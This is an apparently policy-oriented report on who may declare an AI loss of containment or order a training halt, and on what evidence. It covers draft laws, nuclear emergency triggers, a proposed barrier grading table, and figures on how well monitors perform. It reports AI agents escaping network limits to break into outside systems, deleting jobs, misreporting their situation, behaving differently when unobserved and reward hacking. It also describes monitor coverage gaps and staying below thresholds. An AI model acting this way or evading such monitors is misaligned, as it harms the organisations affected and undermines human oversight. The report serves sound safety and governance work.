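# Declaring loss of containment and voting to shut down AI training: who decides, and on what evidence

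## What a loss-of-containment declaration is and what it sets off

A loss-of-containment declaration is a formal finding that an AI system, or a copy of it, has got past the limits its operator set. Once someone with the authority to make that finding puts it on record, it triggers duties to report, powers to inspect, and possibly an order to stop training. A council of officials or states could also vote to stop training in an emergency, whether or not a system has escaped. Both mechanisms are mostly ideas at present. Companies have halted their own training runs, but no international council has the power to order a halt.

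A frontier model is an AI model about as capable as the best that exist, or more so. Its weights are the numbers, learned from data, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A training run is the computation that produces or changes those weights, and inference is using the finished weights to generate outputs. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight, using tools, creating files, acting on the web or delegating to other agents. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment where such a system can run programs without affecting anything outside.

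Developers now train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks inside sandboxes, so a model can already be acting, with tools, while its weights are still changing. An escape can therefore happen during a training run, before any release, which is why stopping training is a possible response. But a halt only freezes the weights. It doesn't shut down copies running inference elsewhere or bring back anything that has already escaped.

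### Containment and control

Containment means the technical and organisational limits that keep an AI system's actions, network access and weights where its operator intends them to be. Loss of containment is an event in which the system, or a copy of its weights, gets past any of those limits without authorisation. Loss of control is a wider condition in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. If an agent escapes its sandbox and an engineer disconnects it from the network an hour later, that is a loss of containment but probably not a loss of control.

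The phrase "loss of containment" comes from industrial and nuclear safety. Chemical engineers use it when a tank, pipe or valve lets out material it should hold, and a nuclear plant's containment is the structure that keeps radioactive material in if the reactor fails. The analogy to AI is imperfect because an AI system, unlike a leaking gas, might search for weaknesses in its containment. The phrase is not yet a settled legal term for AI, so a law that relied on it would have to define it.

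"Loss of control" has a longer literature than "loss of containment", but its definition is hardly more settled. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition in AI papers, and no common meaning across other safety-critical sectors either. In aviation the term can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flightpath, in cybersecurity to unauthorised access to personal data, and in the nuclear field to a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source.

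Two definitions of loss of control matter most for an emergency halt. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining it would be "extremely costly or impossible". (Their glossary keeps an older wording, "no clear path to regaining control".) The other definition comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The panel's September brief applies the term wherever people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025)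 in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, is close to the UN wording and refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

If agents ignore two stop commands and obey the third, the UN definition arguably applies, because humans could not reliably stop them. The other definition does not, because regaining control took little effort. A definition that applies only once recovery is extremely costly or impossible is a poor trigger for a halt, because by then a halt will be ruinous or useless. The UN definition would apply earlier, but deciding whether humans can "reliably" stop a system requires judging what it would do next time, which can't be settled from logs.

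Loss of containment has the advantage of being a particular event, at a particular time, that investigators can often confirm from records, but it also includes trivial cases. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will produce "crying wolf" alarms, and they sort cases by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. The mildest class, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, up to human extinction. Most losses of containment would probably fall into the mildest class, so a rule that stopped all training at every one would soon lose support.

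Control can also be lost while every limit remains intact. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, where a system undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, where people come to rely on AI for important decisions until their own control is nominal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats loss of control as generally more likely to emerge gradually. A gradual loss may never include an event that anyone could declare, so if a halt is the right response, someone will have to decide on it without waiting for an escape.

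### From first signal to restart

An emergency halt is a chain of separate acts, often by different people, and each link answers its own question.

| Link | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Signal | Has something happened that somebody should look at? |
| Finding | What happened, and how sure are the people who checked? |
| Declaration | Does it meet the written definition, in the judgment of someone entitled to say so? |
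| Halt order | What must stop, where, and for how long? |
| Execution | Has it actually stopped? |
| Review | Was the halt justified, and what failed? |
| Restart | What must the operator show, and to whom, before work resumes? |

The step from finding to declaration is the easiest to overlook. Engineers who read the logs and conclude that an agent reached the internet have made a finding, but that finding doesn't oblige anyone to act. A declaration turns their technical conclusion into a legal or organisational fact. Similarly, a mayor who declares a flood emergency adds nothing to the river gauge's readings, but she opens the shelters and can close the roads.

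Technical plans tend to leave that step out. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes a sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery, close to the standard cycle for handling computer security incidents. (He uses "containment" to mean stopping an incident already under way, whereas "loss of containment" refers to the failure of limits that were already in place.) Someone must have the authority to order a response once an incident is verified, and he handles this differently for two kinds of incident. For accidental ones, such as automated systems interacting faster than people can follow, he wants automatic circuit-breakers that are set up in advance and quick to reset, like the trading halts on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a reactor. For adversarial ones, where an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, he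 wants officials to authorise escalation step by step and maintain it until they have verified that the threat is gone.

An accidental spiral ends once someone breaks the connection that feeds it, while an adversary adapts. But people can seldom tell from the first signal which kind of incident they face. Unusual traffic leaving a training cluster looks much the same whether the cause is a misconfigured server or an agent copying itself out. This is the main argument for a provisional halt, a short stop on limited evidence while people check the facts. A provisional halt changes the usual order, because training stops straight after the signal, before the finding and any declaration.

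Speed matters across the whole sequence. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an op-ed about military systems, proposes adding up the time it takes to detect the problem, decide, deliver the intervention and confirm its effect. If the total exceeds the time left before unacceptable harm, the intervention comes too late, however promptly any one person acted. The op-ed also illustrates why execution needs its own link. In a hypothetical logistics system, an operator withdraws the software's authority to redirect shipments and the main screen acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through another service.

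Restarting is a separate decision for a similar reason. A stopped system may still be in the state that caused the trouble, and Gruetzemacher warns that lifting emergency measures before eliminating the threat restores the earlier conditions. An adversarial system may also have left dormant copies on other machines. The decision to restart therefore has to depend on what the operator can show about the cause, and a halt without incident is only weak evidence about that.

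### Two routes to a halt

The person declaring a loss of containment decides whether an event meets a definition written in advance. This is a question of fact, so the decision can be wrong, and another person with the same logs can check it.

The council votes on whether to stop training. Members can weigh the cost of idle data centres, the chance that a rival carries on and the quality of the evidence, and reasonable people can disagree. They can also hold a vote when no model has escaped. For example, they might consider a halt because a model did far better than expected on a test of hacking ability.

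One argument for having a declaration stop training automatically is that it would be fast, and nobody could acknowledge an escape and then delay the halt. But whoever makes the finding would also be responsible for the losses from the halt, and would be tempted to conclude that the facts fall just short of the definition. A company's own safety officer would feel this pressure most. Separating the finding from the order to halt reduces some of that pressure, but requires a second decision when time is short. One compromise is for the declaration to start a provisional halt, with a vote required for anything longer.

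In an invented case, a company is training a model on programming tasks. At two in the morning, one of its agents reaches the open internet through a misconfigured server. Engineers notice after forty minutes and close the route. The logs cover thirty of those minutes and show the agent downloading public software manuals, but nobody knows what it did in the other ten.

Suppose the rules define a loss of containment as any unauthorised passage through a network limit. The responsible official declares one that morning, which requires the company to hand over its logs and warn other firms that use the same server software. She does not order a halt, because the route is closed, the agent is no longer running, and she sees no one whom a wider stop would protect. Now suppose instead that the definition covers only cases in which weights or a running copy leave the company's machines. The surviving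 logs show no sign of this, so she makes no declaration. An emergency council meets anyway and votes for a seven-day stop, because of the ten missing minutes and because four other developers rely on the same software.

### Who can stop a run today

Loss of containment became a practical problem in 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the relevant behaviours had appeared only in rudimentary form, in laboratory settings, and that models showing them typically failed in basic ways or got caught. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no human directing the individual steps. The brief, which is quoted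 in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, found simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The panel offers two explanations, which call for different remedies. The default explanation is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, in which case the remedy is better security, and a training halt mostly provides time to build it. The graver possibility is that current training methods lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. If so, further training by the same methods may make the problem worse, and a halt addresses the cause. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it holds that stopping this one incident gives no assurance about more capable agents.

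For now, the power to stop a run lies mainly with whoever operates it. The developer can end the job because it controls the machines. A testing body can likewise stop its own tests. Eurasia Review reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, terminated the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. An organisation affected by someone else's agents can only defend its own systems, because it doesn't control the machines running those agents.

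Governments' powers are scattered. The recent AI rules that Stix and colleagues survey address loss of control mainly by placing duties on developers. California's Senate Bill 53 lists it among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report, and the EU's Code of Practice calls on them to assess and mitigate the risk. A duty to report an incident does not give a government the power to stop a training run, which bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act are meant to provide.

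No international body can order a halt to AI training. *AI explained*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), describes the role of the UN's scientific panel as scientific rather than regulatory, and whether the Security Council could use its general powers to order a halt is untested. *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, from dpa-AFX, reports that 22 countries adopted a declaration on 21 September that AI must remain under human direction and control. It also reports that Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Because the trigger would be what a model can do, states could meet before anything had escaped, but what they could then order is still open.

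## Defining the event: what counts as loss of containment

Officials need a written definition of loss of containment before they can declare one. The closest legal texts so far define incidents that a company must report or that would let a government intervene. The closest research classifies losses of control by severity. These definitions vary considerably, mostly because their drafters made a few basic choices differently.

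A drafter can define loss of containment by the boundary a system crossed or by the harm it did. A boundary test catches an escape early but also counts trivial crossings. A harm threshold excludes those and is easy to defend in public, but it delays the declaration. For example, a copy of a model's weights might sit on a stranger's server for weeks before it costs anyone money.

An agent's aims are harder to establish than its actions. Engineers can see in a log that an agent opened a file of passwords, but they have to infer from the rest of its behaviour whether it did so to finish its assigned task or to get round a restriction, and competent engineers can disagree.

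Drafters also have to decide how the definition should treat tests. Red-teamers provoke a system into misbehaving to find its weaknesses, and they could hardly work if every success counted as an emergency. But the break-in at Hugging Face began in training and evaluation, so a definition that excludes tests may leave out the place where an escape is most likely.

The last choice is between one threshold and several grades of severity. With one threshold, a forty-minute lapse in network controls and a stolen model count as the same kind of event. Grades separate them, but people will argue about which grade applies.

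### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill with text dated 13 July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act if the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines a covered incident as any one of four things.

| Covered incident | What would settle whether it happened |
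|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | Mostly logs: the instruction, and what the system and its operators did next |
| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | A count of deaths and losses, evidence of cause, and records of what the developer intended |
| The system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | For an action, two independent records that disagree; for a capability or intention, inference |
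| A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | A judgment about goals |

The shutdown clause comes closest to describing something an engineer can observe directly. For example, logs could show that an authorised person sent a stop command at 14:02 and that the process was still running at 14:10. But a broken network link could also cause this, so interference has to mean more than a failed shutdown. The clause also doesn't specify who has to interfere. It would cover an employee who blocks a lawful shutdown as well as an agent that disables the command, whereas the concealment clause covers only concealment by the system itself.

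Auditors can add up deaths and losses, but rarely in the first week. The $100 million figure has a precedent, though the drafters may not have had it in mind. Stix and colleagues report that in a 2011 risk assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security treated an earthquake, a flood or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure as a national-level event if direct losses exceeded that amount. Developers write down much of what they want a system to do, which helps in judging whether a loss was "unintended". Proving that the system caused the loss will often be harder.

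Investigators need a second source to establish concealment, because a monitor has no record of what it missed. If an agent deletes its command history but the cloud provider's records still show the commands, those records come close to proving that it concealed an action, though someone could still argue that it was tidying up. A hidden capability is harder to establish. A model that does badly on a hacking test and later hacks well may have held back the first time, or the testers may have set it up poorly. To show that a system concealed an intention, investigators must first show that it had one.

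The loss-of-control clause depends on goals throughout. Under it the bill lists four behaviours:

- acting against instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context
- changing operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights

All of these behaviours leave traces, but the definition introduces them with "including", as examples of pursuing an unintended goal. On the natural reading, an official who has proved that a model reached its own weights must still find that it was pursuing a goal nobody intended. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal drafted a better definition for an emergency trigger in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Their definition, which Stix and colleagues reproduce, shares much of the wording but makes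 the behaviours alternatives. Altering safety constraints without authorisation is enough by itself, and pursuing different goals is a separate item on the list.

The difference matters because "goal" is ambiguous. Suppose a developer sets an agent to pass a programming test, and the agent breaks into the server that holds the answers. The developer intended the agent to pass, but not to break in. This is not a loss-of-control scenario if "goal" means only the final aim, but if it also covers the steps along the way, almost any unauthorised act is one. The bill doesn't specify which meaning applies, and a company's lawyers would presumably choose the first.

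The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts all four kinds of incident only when they occur outside red-teaming "or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as structured adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions, but it doesn't define other structured testing. If an agent breaks out of a test, an official could argue that the exemption ended when the agent left the controlled environment. The company could reply that the whole episode was structured testing. Training is hard to classify for the same reason, because an agent in training attempts tasks and receives scores, much as it would in a test. Whether July's break-in was a covered incident depends partly on how far the exemption extends. One more sentence in the bill would fix this by exempting what happens inside the test environment and counting whatever gets out.

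The list includes neither leaving a sandbox nor reaching an unapproved network. So a loss of containment with no resistance, concealment or mass harm could be a covered incident only through the clause on goals. The bill also applies only to companies that offer their system to third parties and, with their affiliates, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and only to systems "developed" with more than $100 million worth of computing power. This excludes a laboratory that is training its first large model and has nothing on sale yet. It also isn't clear that a half-trained model counts as "developed".

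### Reportable incidents in California and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which is already law, defines a "critical safety incident" mostly by the harm it causes. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Loss of control, which the law doesn't define, counts on the same condition. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts. This is a risk that a single incident involving, for example, a model evading its developer's control will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

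The remaining kind of incident requires no injury, only that a model use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The word "deceptive" again raises some of the difficulty about the model's aims. But the exemption for tests is much narrower than in the federal bill, because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If a model deceives its developer during an ordinary coding evaluation, the California definition could apply, while the federal one might exempt it as structured testing.

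Under the law, if a model copied its own weights to a server abroad but deceived nobody and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no critical safety incident to report. The law is better suited to reporting disasters, and some near-disasters, to the state than to catching an escape early.

In the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the EU's drafters separated loss of control, a risk that companies assess in advance, from reportable incidents. The full definition of loss of control, which Barrett and colleagues quote, lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Stix and colleagues point out that, read literally, the definition could cover an AI coding system that wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing, or the OpenAI agent that bought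 something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They reject that reading because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

Reporting duties apply to "serious incidents" instead. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the Code must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly include the removal of a model's weights, even by the model itself. Of the three texts, only this one treats the removal of weights as an incident without also requiring an injury or a finding about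 goals.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the Code's duty to report infrastructure disruptions extends to a model "reasonably suspected" of having caused one. That standard is sensible for reporting, where a mistake only creates some paperwork, but it would be low for a declaration that stopped a training run.

### Two research scales

Researchers have tried to grade these events, but neither of the main attempts provides a trigger. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic impact. They used the same estimate for both severity and difficulty of interruption, so the scale measures only economic impact. The "deviation" class ends at about $1.4 billion, the highest economic threshold in the 2011 risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. Eight scenarios fell into the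 "bounded" class and four into the "strict" class, and the lowest estimate was about $30 billion.

Stix and colleagues infer from this that less damaging events, including everything AI systems had done up to 2025, aren't loss of control. That follows if the aim is to describe the concerns in the literature. But it makes a poor rule for emergencies, because on the morning after an escape nobody knows how much damage it will do. Stix and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine". Their figures also conflict with the proposed federal bill, which would count an unintended $200 million outage as a covered incident even though it is only a deviation on their scale.

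Gruetzemacher grades incidents by the response they merit. Class 0 covers incidents that people can stop with local measures, up to disrupting a single data centre. Class 1 merits real restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network, and Class 2 merits a widespread emergency shutdown that could extend to electric power. Stopping one company's training run at one site would be only a Class 0 measure.

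Gruetzemacher's scale is circular as a definition, because it classifies events by the response they merit and so can't help an official decide how to respond. He also leaves detection and verification out of his scope, taking it as given that somebody already knows what has happened. Still, the scale includes whether the operator can stop the event without outside help, which people can often judge while it is happening. Gruetzemacher also describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped but hasn't yet spread to redundant machines. If that is right, a useful trigger has to be observable within that window, which rules out most measures of harm.

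### How nuclear plants fix their triggers

Nuclear operators have had to write observable, graded triggers for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each power plant's emergency plan to include a scheme of emergency action levels. The NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) defines an emergency action level as a "predetermined, site-specific, observable threshold" for a condition in the plant. Crossing the threshold puts the plant into one of four emergency classes. In increasing order of severity, these are Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency.

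The same symptom can appear at every severity level. A 2019 NRC document ranks four conditions for a reactor that is losing coolant. The mildest is an unplanned loss that lasts 15 minutes or longer, and the second is a loss of coolant inventory without those qualifications. The third is a loss that affects the plant's ability to remove the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown. The most serious is a loss that affects the integrity of the fuel's metal cladding while the containment is also under challenge. The operator does not have to work out why the coolant is falling before choosing a level.

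Plants build these schemes from NEI 99-01, which the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, writes and the NRC endorses. Besides individual action levels, it sets thresholds for the three barriers that keep radioactive material in: the fuel cladding, the reactor coolant system and the containment building. Each barrier can be intact, potentially lost or lost, and the combination determines the emergency class. A loss or potential loss of the cladding or the coolant system is an Alert. A loss or potential loss of any two barriers is a Site Area Emergency. A General Emergency requires the loss of two barriers and at least the potential loss of the third.

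The containment building gets less weight than the other two barriers. A loss or potential loss of containment alone used to be classed as an Unusual Event, but the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 99-01 Revision 5 to Revision 6 Change Summary* (2012) lists that event as deleted. The deletion seems sensible, because a leaky building needs repair, but little can escape from it while the fuel and pipes are sound. The AI equivalent is a hole in a firewall while no agent is running.

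Since 2011, the NRC's rules have required operators to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes. The clock starts when the instruments show that a level has been exceeded, even if nobody has yet understood the readings. Operators may not use the 15 minutes to try to fix the problem and avoid declaring. The rules also require the plant to be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring.

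AI law has nothing like this. The federal bill and the California law both allow 15 days for an ordinary report, counted from when the company discovers or becomes aware of the incident, so a company that looks less closely can report later. California shortens the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines apply only to reporting and don't require anyone to decide whether an emergency exists.

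A 15-minute limit is realistic only because engineers calculated the thresholds in advance. While the scheme was being developed, NRC staff asked to restore precalculated radiation-monitor levels. These let an operator compare a meter reading with a number on a card instead of estimating a dose during an emergency.

### A three-barrier table for AI

The table below adapts the barrier method to AI. It is only an illustration, and no regulator or company uses it. The execution environment is the sandbox or set of machines that an agent has permission to run on.

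| Barrier | Potentially lost | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Execution environment | The agent holds a password or permission that nobody granted it, or logging in the sandbox has been down for 15 minutes while the agent ran | The agent has run commands on a machine outside its permitted environment |
| Network | An unapproved route to the outside was open while the agent ran, and the logs can't show that it went unused | Data has left the operator's network, or the agent has reached an outside machine, by an unapproved route |
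| Weights | An unauthorised person or agent had the means to copy the weights, and the logs can't show that no copy left | A usable copy of the weights is on a machine that the operator doesn't control |

Any entry in the right-hand column is a loss of containment. An entry in the middle column isn't one yet, though it might justify a provisional halt while people investigate.

The grade depends on which barriers are lost or potentially lost, and the highest grade that fits applies. Grade 1 is a potential loss of the execution environment or the network. Grade 2 is the loss of either, or a potential loss of the weights. Grade 3 is the loss of both, or the loss of either together with a potential loss of the weights. Grade 4 is the loss of the weights, regardless of the other barriers. This last rule departs from the nuclear scheme because these barriers aren't nested, so someone can take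 the weights out while every sandbox is intact.

In an invented case, an agent in a training run finds a password in a configuration file and uses it to run commands on a neighbouring server. The server has no route to the internet and no access to the weights. The execution environment is lost but the other barriers hold, so the event is Grade 2. If the server could instead read the weights and send files to the internet, and its access log was switched off, nobody could tell whether the agent had copied anything. The network and the weights would both be potentially lost, and the event would be Grade 3, even though the agent's known behaviour was the same. Grading the event this way gives the company a reason to keep the log on, though it may seem harsh.

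In a second invented case, a thief uses an engineer's stolen login to copy the weights to a rented server abroad. No AI agent does anything unusual. This is Grade 4, because the weights have left the developer's control. It would not be a covered incident under the federal bill unless something further happened, because the bill's clause on weights concerns a system that gains access to its own weights. In California it would become a critical safety incident only if it led to serious enough harm. Under the EU Code it would surely count as a serious breach, so a signatory would have five days to report it.

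The theft also shows why a grade shouldn't automatically trigger a halt order. Stopping the company's training does nothing about the stolen copy, and would help only if the thief still has access and could take the next version too. The Grade 2 event might be a stronger reason to halt, because the agent that found the password is still in training and may be learning to look for passwords.

### The case against fixed triggers

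A list written in advance covers only what its writers thought of. If an agent persuades an engineer to give it wider access, every permission is authorised and no barrier in the table has fallen. The table would also miss agents in separate sandboxes that start coordinating through a file store they all have permission to use. Revising the list can be slow, too. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems every year, but it provides no such update for the definition of a covered incident, so changing that definition would presumably take an act of Congress.

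Developers can also follow the wording of a definition while defeating its purpose. If the law exempts structured testing, they have a reason to call more of their work structured testing. If a 15-minute gap in the logs counts as a potential loss, they have a reason to keep gaps to 14 minutes. The nuclear rule against using the declaration period as a grace period exists because operators have an obvious motive to fix the problem first and never declare it. Unlike a reactor, an AI agent working against its operators might have read the published thresholds and could keep each of its steps just below them.

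Fixed triggers still need interpretation. The NRC issued its first guidance on action levels in 1979, and the industry is still asking what some of them mean. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question* (10 June 2026) concerns how one type of reactor should apply the trigger for "inability to shut down the reactor". If that phrase needs clarifying even for a reactor, "interference with a shutdown instruction" will need clarifying for software agents too.

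The standard reply is to keep the list and add a residual clause, which lets a named person declare an emergency on conditions that the list omits. Nuclear schemes have such a clause for each emergency class, so the plant's emergency director can declare that class if they judge that other conditions amount to it. The wording of the clause matters. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition ends with a residual clause of a sort, covering a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". But AI systems behave unpredictably every day, and harm to humanity is a very high threshold for a first alarm.

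A more usable clause would let the official apply her judgment to individual barriers. She could treat a barrier as lost or potentially lost on evidence that the table doesn't mention, if she recorded her reasons. She could raise a grade this way but never lower one, because the power to lower it would expose her again to pressure from the company.

This deals reasonably well with the persuaded engineer and the shared file store. It helps less with an agent that stays below every threshold, because somebody first has to notice the pattern. Officials may also be slow to use the clause, because they would have to answer for a false alarm themselves instead of pointing to the table.

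## How much evidence is enough to halt, and how much to declare

Even with a good definition of loss of containment, an official rarely knows at first whether it has happened. She has an alert or two and an incomplete log, and waiting for more evidence can allow more harm. In July's break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

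How sure a decision-maker needs to be depends on the action. A weak signal can justify pausing one training run for a day, but announcing that an AI system has escaped or ordering every developer to stop requires stronger evidence.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The times in this table are rough.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How fast it arrives | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and access logs | The developer and its cloud provider | Recorded in seconds, but people may take days to notice | Harmless faults look like attacks, and a gap in the log looks like calm |
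| Automated monitors of reasoning and actions | The developer | Minutes to hours | They may read only a sample, and a model's false reasoning can convince them |
| Reports from outside victims | The victim, then the police or the press | Days | They show that somebody broke in, but seldom who |
| Traces of copied weights | The developer, its cloud provider, or whoever finds the copy | Minutes for a transfer alarm, months for a stray copy | Routine backups look similar, and a skilled thief may leave no trace |
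| Forensic review | The developer and any investigators it admits | Weeks to months | It depends on surviving records, and the company is often investigating itself |
| The model's own statements | The developer | At once | The model may be wrong about its situation, or misreport it |

In July, it took several of these together for anyone to understand what had happened. Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on the 16th, and OpenAI contacted it the next day only as a customer worried about its own data. On the 19th a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, as another had on 27 June, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation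 had found the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have proved much alone, but their combined records nearly settled the question nine days after the first intrusion.

A lack of alerts is reassuring only if monitoring would have caught a problem. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's own report, describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. No monitoring covered the agent, so staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes another case. For eleven months, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the absence of alerts was not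 evidence that nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse, which is real evidence, though it came late.

Copying weights is easier to notice because the files are so large. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists limits on outgoing bandwidth, which make it slow to move several terabytes, and a rule that a second employee must approve access. A theft might leave a record of an unusual transfer, or of an approval that nobody remembers giving. But Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies, and doesn't claim that they would stop a state that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI's agents exploited such flaws in July. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that no capable attacker, human or AI, has taken a copy.

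The model's own account is the quickest evidence to get, but Anthropic found that it can easily mislead. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had attacked real organisations during security tests. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in a later assessment of these incidents (2026), after researchers reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in its transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

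An admission is still much more useful to investigators than a denial, because it may include the name of a server or file they can check.

### How well current monitors perform

A monitor is usually another AI model that reads an agent's actions and, often, its chain of thought, the text in which the agent reasons before acting. The monitor's detection rate is the share of attacks it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Developers have to stage attacks to measure the detection rate because they have so few real ones.

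The monitor in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report was itself a Claude model. For more than 90% of employees, it checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands their coding agents made. It caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks that Anthropic meant to be subtle, 98% of 46 attacks from outside researchers, and all 37 simple ones from the UK's AI Security Institute. In real use, it raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model filtered out common false positives, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts.

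By April, Anthropic had two main monitors, which it described in a risk update on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

| What the monitor reads | Test | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's output and reasoning | Staged sabotage, chosen for stealth | 96% |
| The agent's output and reasoning | Single pieces of synthetic reasoning about harmful acts | 72% |
| The agent's output and reasoning | Ordinary internal traffic | 1.2% |
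| The same, plus the prompt | Synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour | 100% |
| The same, plus the prompt | Real internal transcripts with reckless or risky behaviour | 5 of 7 |
| The same, plus the prompt | Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The table leaves out some deliberately difficult tests on which Anthropic reports much lower rates. Among the tests shown, the monitor that also reads the prompt did worse on the real transcripts than on the synthetic ones. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they give reason to suspect that the easier synthetic tests make the monitors look better than they are. The traffic figures are roughly false-alarm rates, because nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless.

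Most flags never reach a researcher. A second stage discards 95% of those raised by the monitor that also reads the prompt. Anthropic planted five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise in one day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview deleted many computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage discarded the flags.

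A monitor's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. ai.rud.is points out that the incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating in August all occurred in a category of traffic where the monitor read 0.2% of actions. If the monitor samples actions independently at that rate and an agent takes 100 harmful actions, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is 18%. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

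Training needs its own monitors, because the April system didn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Anthropic tested a training monitor on reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a score without doing the task as intended. The monitor flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough for them to be rated a severe issue. It did much worse in a more adversarial test, though Anthropic considers that test unrealistic.

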